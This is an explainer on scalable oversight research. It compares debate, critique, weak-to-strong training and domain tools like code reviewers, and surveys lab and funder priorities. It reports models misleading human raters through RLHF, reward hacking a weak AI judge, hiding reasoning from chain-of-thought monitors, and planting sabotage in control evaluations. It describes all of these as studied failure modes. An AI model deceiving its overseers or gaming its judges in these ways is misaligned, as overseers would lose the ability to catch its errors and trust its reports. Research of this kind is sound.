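# General oversight protocols or domain-specific tools: where scalable oversight research should invest

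## What is the difference between a general oversight protocol and a domain-specific tool?

Scalable oversight is a field of AI safety research on how people, or weaker AI models, can judge work by AI systems that they could not judge well unaided. Some researchers design general protocols, such as a debate between two AI systems, whose rules stay the same whatever the subject of the task. Others build domain-specific tools, such as a program that reviews computer code, which help with one kind of work and use that field's own data, software or rules. Both approaches draw on the same pool of researchers and money.

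General oversight protocols and domain-specific tools both address a problem that comes from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, the developer trains a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and then adjusts the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings. Raters' approval is a good measure of correctness only when they catch mistakes, and they often miss mistakes in long or technical answers. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares the model to a student with a less intelligent teacher, who may learn to write answers that get high marks even when the student knows they are flawed. It describes systematic errors as the hard case, because a capable model can learn the predictable ways raters go wrong and exploit them.

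### What raters missed in 2024

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training, using two kinds of task where the researchers could establish the right answer independently. In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it had to write a program that passed a full set of tests, 34 per problem on average.

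For reading, they tried two reward models. One imitated human verdicts on the same task, and the other imitated the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. Evaluators in their pilot study had judged programs similarly, writing two or three easy tests and checking nothing else.

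They then hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 engineering and computer science students for the programming task. These evaluators had three minutes per reading question, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes per program, which they could run. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
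|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. After RLHF, the reading model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, and its wrong programs passed the few tests evaluators wrote.

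The reading result has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that in roughly 86–88% of cases the remaining text did not contain the answer, so the model could not learn to answer correctly. The reward model never received the story, so it could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. When Chandna and colleagues supplied full stories to both, switched to a newer model and let it reason step by step, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking (a rising reward with no gain in correctness) disappeared. The newer set-up also showed no reward hacking with the cut stories, though the model learned little.

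This partial replication covered one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. The original team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that many developers truncate their inputs, and that withholding the story imitated raters who have no time to check a long source. The critics also found truncated inputs in about a third of the programming problems, but said they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect there.

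The programming result is therefore the stronger of the two, though it comes from ten evaluators and one small, outdated model. The corrected reading run is still informative about oversight, because training on approval produced correct answers once the model and its judge both had the material needed to settle the question. Later evidence also supports the original worry. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%, but it also made empty rhetoric and unverified claims more frequent.

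Raters also fail in a way that better checking would not fix. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings on questions of value are not real opinions. Dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Scalable oversight mostly deals with a narrower problem, where a right answer exists and the rater fails to find it.

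### The methods

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a version in which the judge's final confidence determines the debaters' rewards. If the judge ends up 75% sure of answer A, the debater for A gets a small reward and its opponent gets a small penalty. Debaters must back factual claims with evidence the judge can inspect, and a judge who has not seen a satisfactory case can stay at 50–50. Debate works only if true arguments tend to persuade the judge better than false ones.

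Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for an answer without an opponent and a judge questions it. Experimenters normally assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a stand-in for RLHF at its worst, when raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper also tests "open" consultancy, in which the AI system chooses which answer to argue for, as a chatbot does in ordinary use.

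In *critique*, a model called the critic points out errors in another model's answer, and the judge reads the criticism alongside the answer. Because critique doesn't need opposing sides, it suits open-ended work, where there may be no pair of rival answers to argue over.

*Weak-to-strong training* leaves the judge as weak as before. A developer trains a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels, mistakes included, and hopes that the stronger model will outperform its supervisor. The standard measure is the performance gap recovered:

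(score after training on weak labels − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (score after training on correct labels − weak supervisor's score)

If the supervisor gets 60% right, and the strong model gets 70% when trained on the supervisor's labels but would get 80% with correct labels, the model has recovered half the gap. Ansh Radhakrishnan, an Anthropic researcher writing on the Alignment Forum, describes strengthening the judge and learning well from a weak one as two approaches to the same problem that developers can combine. For instance, a rater might read a model's critiques before choosing between two answers, and the developer might then train only on the choices the rater felt sure about.

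One domain-specific tool is a *code reviewer*, which reads a proposed change to a program and reports likely bugs and security holes. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's reviewer as a check on output alongside other safeguards, such as monitoring a model's reasoning and actions. A *proof checker*, such as Lean, verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. It applies fixed logical rules, so a persuasive but invalid argument fails. A *claim checker* splits a text into factual claims and tests each against sources.

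### Three meanings of "general"

People who call an oversight method general may mean that its rules do not mention the task (general rules), that its developers trained the system on many domains (general training), or that someone has measured a benefit in many domains (general results). A method can be general in one of these senses but not another, and arguments about where to invest often switch between them.

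Debate's rules are general, in that the same instructions can be used for a question about a short story and a question about organic chemistry. Kenton and colleagues tested whether its results are also general by running one set of rules on nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped on reading tasks where the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, but elsewhere its advantage was small or absent. Whether debate works in many domains therefore depends on the comparison. The comparison with the judge alone is the tougher test, because a protocol that does no better than the judge alone adds nothing.

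A protocol with general rules still needs a judge, and that person or model will have experience of only some subjects. Bowman planned to train judges on many subjects where people can check the answers, then have them judge a harder and less familiar one. He called it a big open question whether the skill would carry over.

A code critic, by contrast, has a narrow purpose but may be partly general in its training, because it can start as a language model trained on a wide range of text and then be trained further on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critics at OpenAI to find faults in code, then ran them on ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless. The critics found hundreds of errors, although most of those tasks did not involve code. This is weaker evidence that the critics' results are general, because a count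 of errors found does not show how many they missed.

A funder would presumably most like to pay for general results. The measure of generality is transfer, meaning how much of a method's measured benefit remains on tasks, data or models other than those it was developed on. Radhakrishnan distinguishes transfer to harder tasks from transfer to a different field of about the same difficulty. His example is training AI systems on the design of secure cryptography, where people can give strong supervision, and then using them for AI safety research, where people can't. He expects transfer between fields to be easier than transfer to harder tasks, but he offers this only as intuition and exempts distant pairs such as cryptography and population ethics.

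### Sandwiching

To measure any of this, researchers need tasks that are too hard for the judge but have answers that someone can verify. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed choosing tasks where the AI model's ability is sandwiched between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts use an oversight method to get good work out of the model, and the experts only score the result at the end. If experts helped earlier, the experiment would no longer resemble a future in which no human expert is good enough. Cotra hoped the exercise would yield "scalable and domain-general techniques".

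Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version using the most basic method available, a chat with the model. Participants answered specialised exam questions and, under a five-minute limit, questions about long stories. Existing answer keys replaced live experts.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
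|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model closed about 40% of the gap between the model alone and the experts on the exam questions, and about 37% on the story questions. These figures come from four participants per task, after the researchers excluded one from each group who had done better unaided than the model. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which real overseers would not.

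Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the exam data and reached a less hopeful conclusion. Participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to get the question right. Part of the success could come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy beats either party alone even if nobody detects an error by the model, but it stops working as models come to know everything their users know. In their own experiment, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language, with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. The assisted participants scored 71%, so they would have done better to copy the model's answers. An oversight method's score means little unless it beats both unaided people and simply accepting the model's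 answers.

Sandwiching can test both tools and protocols, so it is the closest thing the field has to a common yardstick. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. It presents a system that turns a vague request for a website into a tree of small multiple-choice decisions that a non-expert can handle. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting specification met 55% of the user's requirements, compared with 36% after free-form chat and 46% with no conversation. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain over no conversation was only about two percentage points. In most of these tests, another language model played the user, and the closest thing to an expert was usually a language model too. The decision tree's rules are fairly general and could in principle apply to any kind of planning, but the tests covered only websites, so they don't show whether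 it works elsewhere.

Any sandwiching design needs a source of reliable answers, so it can test oversight only on work that somebody can still check. Radhakrishnan adds that a deceptive model might recognise which subjects can be checked and behave well on those.

### Two tasks, two kinds of help

Suppose an AI system proposes a change to a company's payment software, and the person who must approve it has never seen most of the code. Under debate, one AI system would argue that the change is safe and another that it contains a bug. The second might point to a line that charges a customer twice if the connection drops. The first might answer by citing a check elsewhere in the program, and the approver would decide between them. With weak-to-strong training, the company would train a strong model on the approver's past verdicts and hope it learned to spot bugs rather than copy the approver's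 mistakes.

A code reviewer would search the rest of the program for everything the change affects, possibly run some tests, and return a short list of suspected faults, without the argument. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reported that OpenAI's reviewer did significantly better with access to the whole code repository than with the change alone. The same talk describes the reviewer and the code writer as parts of one model, Codex, so they could share blind spots. A proof checker could rule out the double charge altogether, but only if somebody first wrote a formal specification of what the software should do and a proof that it does so.

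Suppose the AI system has written a one-page summary of a drug trial, reporting that the drug halved relapses in adults over 60 with few side effects. A claim checker would split this into separate claims about the size of the effect, the age group and the side effects, and look up each one in the trial report. How it presents the findings matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that people relied too heavily on an assistant that displayed its own verdict and explanation, and trusted it more sensibly when it showed only search results and evidence.

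If every claim in the summary is accurate, a checker of this kind has nothing to report, even if the summary misleads, for example by omitting that a third of the patients dropped out. A debater or critic could raise the omission, because debate and critique allow any objection. But the judge then has to decide whether the objection is a good one, with no database or test suite to settle it.

In practice, general protocols and domain-specific tools already overlap. When Kenton and colleagues ran debates about articles that the judge could not see, they gave the debaters and the judge a tool that checked whether each quotation appeared in the article. Bowman's debaters could also offer code for the judge to run as evidence. Much of a judge's ability to tell an honest debater from a dishonest one may come from such checks, each of which works only for a particular kind of evidence.

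## What have the leading AI labs chosen to work on?

Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each named scalable oversight as a research priority, but their work has diverged. OpenAI's best-documented oversight work is now a pair of tools for its coding product, Anthropic publishes mostly on auditing and monitoring models, and Google DeepMind continues to work on debate.

None of the three labs publishes how it divides staff or computing power among research directions. Comparisons have to rest on what researchers said they would do, what they published, and what their companies deployed, and these can differ. A lab may publish nothing for years about a project that occupies most of a team, or deploy a tool that only a few people built.

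### OpenAI

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people, mainly by building an AI system that could do alignment research. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time of the announcement, a rare case of a lab putting a number on its commitment.

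Leike's background was in general oversight methods. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan (2023) introduced him as having spent four years at DeepMind working on RLHF and recursive reward modelling, in which developers train AI assistants on easier tasks and then use them to help people evaluate harder ones. His team at OpenAI nevertheless worked on general methods and domain-specific tools at the same time. In December 2023 it published a large study of weak-to-strong training, in which GPT-2-level models supervised GPT-4. It also developed CriticGPT, the code critic that OpenAI described in June 2024.

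Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and by June OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike, who joined Anthropic in May, wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, so the 20% promise is a poor guide to what it received. Arb Research, a consultancy that surveys the field, listed several safety teams at OpenAI in its 2025 review but found no named successor to Superalignment and no public alignment agenda. In February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*), but that was a later, separate group, and its closure is not evidence about oversight research either way.

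OpenAI continued its critic work within Codex, its coding agent. Maja Trębacz, who co-wrote the CriticGPT paper, was later lead author on the code reviewer, which OpenAI trained as part of the models behind Codex. Trębacz and colleagues developed the reviewer with the Codex team. They credit CriticGPT with shaping their methods but say that it was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. In her talk, Trębacz described a pilot within her own team, followed by releases across OpenAI and then to outside users. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. The same researchers followed it with a second Codex tool. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or refuses a coding agent's requests to act outside its restricted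 environment.

OpenAI's code review project kept a connection to research after it became a product. In its job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, OpenAI credits the work to an alignment team that combines long-term questions with short deployment sprints, on projects that typically run for three to six months. Trębacz presented code review as scalable oversight in practice. She hoped that records of how developers respond to the reviewer's comments would provide training signals for recursive reward modelling. The domain-specific tool would then supply data for a general method, but she reported no results from trying this.

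Outsiders also can't work out how many people work on general protocols and how many on domain-specific tools. OpenAI's *Hello World*, the opening post of its alignment blog, describes alignment and safety research as the shared work of many teams, so even a complete staff list for the dedicated teams would miss some of the people involved.

OpenAI has no comparable successor to weak-to-strong training, at least in public. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of the company's thinking. In it, Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that alignment training commonly relies on AI judges, which reward a model for following written principles. He considers this method very effective in the average case but brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covers.

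OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether the training has worked has been chain-of-thought monitoring, which means inspecting the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. The rules for monitoring are general, but it does a different job from debate or weak-to-strong training. It mainly helps detect bad intentions, and a model with good intentions can still give a wrong answer that its judge accepts.

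Pachocki also reports that OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less. Newer models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, some of which the developer has to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He hopes to reverse some of this decline, partly by training monitors with access to the network's internals.

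The first priority he lists for the company is an automated AI researcher that would help solve alignment, which is close to what Superalignment set out to build in 2023. He says little about how people would tell whether that researcher's findings were right. OpenAI's plans therefore still require scalable oversight, even though the team that was meant to supply it is gone.

### Anthropic

Anthropic began with debate. In his December 2023 talk, Bowman called human-judged debate between AI systems the "main agenda" that he and his collaborators at Anthropic and New York University were pursuing to get truthful answers. They had three projects under way. In the first, students from the university's debating team played all the roles in debates about short stories, because language models could not yet argue about the stories reliably. In the second, versions of Claude 2 each wrote one long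 argument, and a version of Claude 2 judged the arguments. The third was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that the group wrote so that it could later test debate on questions far beyond the judge's knowledge.

According to Quanta Magazine, the first empirical evidence that debate between two language models helps a judge recognise the truth came from Anthropic in February 2024 and Google DeepMind in July 2024.

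Later that year Bowman set out his wider plan in *The Checklist* (2024), which he stressed was his own view and not a commitment by Anthropic. He called scalable oversight the "central pillar" of aligning the first AI systems able to automate research, and he was most interested in methods for training trustworthy agents on complex, open-ended tasks. But he thought that external safeguards, such as automated monitoring and deliberate attempts to break a system's defences, might matter as much as conventional alignment work, largely because progress on them looked easier to measure. He also described interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as one of the main bets that set Anthropic apart.

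The January 2025 list of recommended research directions was general throughout. In it, Anthropic staff described five approaches to oversight:

- *Systematic rater error:* use the model's own abilities to build a better reward signal than the raters' flawed one.
- *Recursive oversight:* train AI assistants on an imperfect signal, use them to produce a better one, and repeat.
- *Weak-to-strong training:* measure how well it works and find ways to improve it.
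- *Easy-to-hard generalisation:* train only on problems that people can label correctly, and hope that the skill extends to harder ones.
- *Honesty:* find out whether a model believes its own answer, even when nobody can judge whether the answer is right.

None of these items names a subject area. The list comes with a warning not to read it as Anthropic's plan. Team members were asked for problems they considered important, and the team wanted others to take on many of these because it lacked the capacity.

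The team's publications since then look quite different. The index of Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* has 19 entries for January to July 2026. Two clearly belong to scalable oversight as the list defined it. One is a project on weak-to-strong training, and the other is a stress test of easy-to-hard methods and of unsupervised elicitation, which means drawing out what a model knows without human labels. At least five entries concern auditing or monitoring, and about four more concern the model's character or how well safety training generalises. No title or summary from 2024 onwards mentions debate.

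A count like this is weak evidence about effort, since a short note and a year's work each count once. The index also omits the February 2024 debate results that Quanta credited to Anthropic, so there may be other unlisted debate work since then. Still, debate was the main agenda of a senior researcher's group in 2023, and two and a half years without an entry on the company's own alignment blog suggests that debate lost that position.

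The weak-to-strong project is the most ambitious of the recent oversight work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents do the research itself. Their co-authors include Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who both helped write OpenAI's original weak-to-strong study. Part of the Superalignment programme, including its ambition to automate alignment research, seems to have moved to Anthropic with its people.

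Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning existing methods on a task in which a model learns to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, and recovered 23% of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspected the problem was that they had drawn out the model's knowledge poorly, rather than the method itself. The result has been published, but the method has not been deployed.

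Wen and colleagues could hand the problem to agents because a computer can score the results. Anthropic researchers took this further in August 2026, when they set similar agents to work on failures such as deception and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), for which public benchmarks exist. They contrasted these with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight. They argued partly on safety grounds that if an objective benchmark determines whether a fix works, an automated researcher can't get a bad one past a fallible human. That seems right insofar as the benchmark is good. Relying on benchmarks also means that automation will speed up the most checkable parts of safety research first, and scalable oversight will benefit only where researchers find a stand-in task that a computer can score.

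Even the meaning of "oversight" has shifted. In November 2026, Anthropic's alignment team page used the heading "evaluation and oversight" for testing whether models stay honest and harmless and for managing unexpected behaviour. The deployed systems on the blog fit that description better than the 2025 list. One example is a monitoring method from February 2025 that summarises Claude's activity in stages. Anthropic uses it to guard the feature that lets Claude operate a computer. Such methods are used to detect misuse and misconduct in many domains, but they are little help in checking whether a drug summary or a proof is correct.

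### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls scalable oversight "amplified oversight". In August 2024 its AGI safety team listed it as one of three "big bets", along with interpretability and testing models for dangerous capabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard that feedback on an AI system's output should be as good as feedback from a person who understood all the reasons behind the output and could reflect on it without limit. The paper gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to check. If a second AI system points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can quickly judge whether the flaw is real.

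Under their plan, a developer doesn't need amplified oversight when software can verify the desired behaviour, because the developer can use the result directly as a reward. For other cases, they intended to focus "most heavily on debate". They thought weak-to-strong training requires a developer to understand and control how a strong model generalises from flawed labels, and they were more hopeful about improving the labels.

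That hope came mostly from debate's theoretical properties. Experimental results at the time were mixed, including those of the team's own nine-task study from 2024. The team also thought better experiments would be hard to design, because a task has to be complex enough that debate can improve on RLHF but simple enough that current models can begin learning it. To demonstrate real-world value, they suggested debates about difficult code and factual accuracy, with human experts as judges.

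*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) reports that the wider safety team had changed direction by the summer of 2026. It was "fully in the midgame" and focused more on getting work into production. A fairly new group called Deep Alignment now works closely with the Gemini teams on the kind of present-day problem that the safety researchers had previously avoided because they thought it a poor analogy for future risks. Other team members had helped put probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, into production as a defence against misuse, and had helped build monitors into AI agents that Google uses internally.

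The amplified oversight group does not fit this pattern. Most of its effort was going into experiments on debate, which it had not published. By July 2026 it had published a theoretical variant called prover-estimator debate, a study of AI help for people who check facts, and a training method called MONA. MONA removes the incentive for a model to pursue a multi-step trick, even one that the overseer could not detect. Anyone judging the group by these papers would have badly underestimated its commitment to debate experiments.

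Shah and Farquhar's remark about "most of the team's effort" is also the most direct statement from any of the three labs about how an oversight group divides its time, but it does not include a staff count. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists amplified oversight as one of several safety teams at the company without giving its size. In 2024 the whole AGI safety team had between 30 and 50 members, depending on who was counted.

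The first of the debate experiments, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLHF with an AI judge in place of human raters), came out a month after the summary. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems. The model wrote a solution as "Alice", then argued as "Bob" that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided whether Alice's answer was correct, and its verdict set the reward for both roles. In the comparison run, the judge saw only Alice's solution, with no argument from Bob.

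Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, so her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. With Bob, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed near it.

| How Alice was trained | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Weak judge, with critic (debate) | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as reward | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues describe this as recovering 45% of the performance gap. This figure isn't comparable to Anthropic's 97%, because the tasks differ and so do the baselines. Kenton and colleagues measure the gap from the accuracy of ordinary training, which uses the weak judge without a critic, whereas the usual definition starts from the weak supervisor's own score. The judge model solved 66.7% of the problems on its own. Measured from that score, debate recovered about 76% of the gap, and ordinary training recovered about 56%.

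The researchers care more about the stability than the two extra points. On a task without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The 2025 plan had human experts judge the debates, but this work gives people a different role. In a companion post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current AI models as judges when training the next generation, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens and nobody could read it in time. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the design. This makes the protocol much cheaper to run, but it replaces the hard question Bowman's group faced, whether a person could judge a debate well, with another. Google DeepMind would need to know whether a person can audit thousands of debates that a fallible model has already judged.

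That judge may be unreliable. In early runs with no length limit on critiques, Bob won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers got their results only after limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer. Even then, Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice had made a catastrophic, irrefutable error. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

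The published evidence for Google DeepMind's debate training comes from maths problems with known answers, where a developer who wanted a better model would skip the debate and reward correct answers directly. The researchers plan to move on to what they call fuzzy tasks, such as writing and open-ended research, perhaps using a more powerful model in place of known answers. They do not report using debate to train any released version of Gemini.

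## What have public and philanthropic funders asked for?

Funders document their preferences more clearly than the labs do, because they have to publish a list of topics before anyone can apply. Funders have issued three large calls since the end of 2023: OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. All three invited work on general protocols, although only OpenAI listed scalable oversight among its main topics. None had a category for domain-specific oversight tools.

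| Call | Opened | Total | Size of each grant | Main topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | $10M | $100,000 to $2M | Weak-to-strong training, interpretability, scalable oversight |
| Open Philanthropy's call | Early 2025 | About $40M | $50,000 to $5M | 21 areas, mostly about misaligned behaviour and model transparency |
| The Alignment Project | July 2025 | £15M, later £27M | £50,000 to £1M | Questions grouped by academic discipline |

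A call for proposals shows what a funder hoped to fund, which may differ from what it did fund. The funder may receive no good proposals on a topic it favours, or may like a proposal on a topic it never asked for. Published awards, where they exist, are therefore better evidence of what funders chose to support.

### OpenAI's fast grants

OpenAI launched its grants with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, the same month it published its weak-to-strong study. It took applications until February 2024. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for grants, and graduate students could apply for a one-year $150,000 fellowship, half for living costs and half for computing and research. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment.

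OpenAI asked questions about three main topics. For weak-to-strong training, it asked whether people can understand and control how strong models generalise from weak supervision. For interpretability, it asked how to understand a model's internals, and whether that could yield a lie detector for AI. For scalable oversight, it asked how AI systems can help people evaluate other AI systems' outputs on complex tasks. It also welcomed work on honesty, resistance to attack, and whether a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning.

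To explain the need for this research, OpenAI imagined a superhuman model that writes a million lines of very complicated code, which nobody could reliably judge to be safe or dangerous. One obvious response would be a better code reviewer, and OpenAI was developing a code critic at about this time. However, OpenAI put all three questions in general terms. An applicant could have proposed a code reviewer under scalable oversight, but the wording did not favor that over debate.

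By June 2024, four months after the deadline, OpenAI had dissolved the team behind the grants.

### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

In April 2022, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) recommended about $16.6 million for alignment projects, according to *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. Open Philanthropy grouped the recipients by research direction, and one direction, "techniques for enhancing human feedback", covered this kind of work. Its recipients included Bowman, the debate researcher at New York University.

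The 2025 call was much larger. Open Philanthropy expected to spend the $40 million within five months. Its spending on technical alignment and oversight in all of 2024 was about $12 million, according to an analysis in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. (Transformer, a news outlet on AI policy, gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy.) The call listed 21 research areas, of which Open Philanthropy starred eight as favourites and said it would set a high bar for three others. Seven of the 21 were about making a model's internals or reasoning more transparent. None was named after scalable oversight, debate, critique or weak-to-strong training.

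Debate did appear inside one of the starred areas, control evaluations. In a control evaluation, researchers assume that some of the AI systems are trying to sabotage their developers, and test whether they would succeed. A "blue team" designs the safeguards and tries to get useful work out of the models. A "red team" decides how the untrustworthy models behave, and wins if those models do a specified harm before the blue team catches them. Open Philanthropy wanted more of these tests, "especially on scalable oversight protocols like AI debate".

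In the payment-software example, the usual debate study would measure how often the approver reaches the right verdict. A control evaluation would instead have the model deliberately plant a bug, perhaps one that diverts money, and count how often the bug gets past the approver.

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the 21 areas, lists debate and the code critics that OpenAI studied as methods to test in this way. The difference between a general protocol and a domain-specific tool evidently mattered little for this purpose. Applicants had to choose tasks that resembled economically valuable work and gave a malicious model a chance to do harm, and both kinds of method can be tested on such tasks.

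The area closest to scalable oversight was "reward hacking of human oversight", which had no star. Open Philanthropy wanted studies of models that learn to exploit human raters' mistakes, and it ruled out projects that only showed a flaw in a trained reward model. It preferred realistic training set-ups and errors severe enough that raters would give high scores to terrible outputs. It suggested using larger models and more realistic feedback to extend the 2024 study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, whose reading result has since come into doubt. It also suggested testing whether debate and similar remedies still work under adversarial pressure, and inventing new remedies that keep working when a model is optimised against them. The last suggestion is the guide's plainest request for new oversight methods.

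Open Philanthropy was more interested in paying for research on how debate fails than in paying for improvements to it. Its call for proposals explained that it expected many current techniques to break down as models become more capable, and that it thought some oversight protocols might fail if AI systems learned to collude unnoticed or to tell a test from a real opportunity to misbehave. If that is right, a funder should want to see a protocol attacked before paying to extend it to new fields. The same applies to a code reviewer that is itself a language model.

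The stars are only limited evidence of priorities, though. Open Philanthropy said that its list leaned towards areas its grant evaluators knew well and was not a ranking of the most important research. It also expected to fund some projects outside all 21 areas. King's College London's *Project to verify AI models with confidence awarded major grant* (2025) reports a £300,000 grant that may have come from this call. The grant funds monitoring rather than scalable oversight. Nicola Paoletti and Osvaldo Simeone are using it to develop ways to detect misaligned behaviour and quantify the detector's confidence.

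### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, is the public funder most clearly committed to a general protocol. Its alignment team puts debate and honesty first in its research agenda. The team considers debate one of the most promising methods of scalable oversight, and its reasons for expecting debate to work in any field are mainly theoretical.

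The UK AI Security Institute's grant programme, the Alignment Project, is broader. The institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals: to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even if they attempt them, and to design systems that don't attempt them. Scalable oversight could serve either goal. But both are about dangerous actions, so a proposal to help people spot errors in medical summaries, for example, would also have to explain how it serves these goals.

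The institute grouped its research questions by academic discipline, from the most theoretical to the most empirical, to attract people from outside AI safety. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, a version of the call on the forum LessWrong, says that many of the alignment questions concern scalable oversight and debate. It attributes this to where the institute's teams and collaborators had worked so far, and warns readers not to take it as a ranking. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* adds that the institute deliberately chose areas it thought the safety community underrated.

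Grouping by discipline seems to favour general questions. For example, the institute wanted to know how a judge can tell whether several pieces of evidence from an AI system are independent. If they all rest on the same hidden assumption, together they may be worth no more than one piece, and a judge who counts them separately will be overconfident. Some theoretical results about debate depend on this independence. A statistician could work on the problem without specifying whether the evidence concerned software or medicine.

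Two of the programme's advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, also stress provable guarantees in their statements for the UK AI Security Institute. Lincoln argues that they are needed because a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure, meaning a training process that will find and exploit any weakness. It is hard to see how a claim checker or code reviewer built on a language model could offer such a guarantee, though a proof checker could for the narrow class of claims it handles.

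### What the Alignment Project funded

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101 and announced 60 awards in February 2026. By then, new backers had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers, so the funding comes partly from the labs. If all £27 million went to those 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000.

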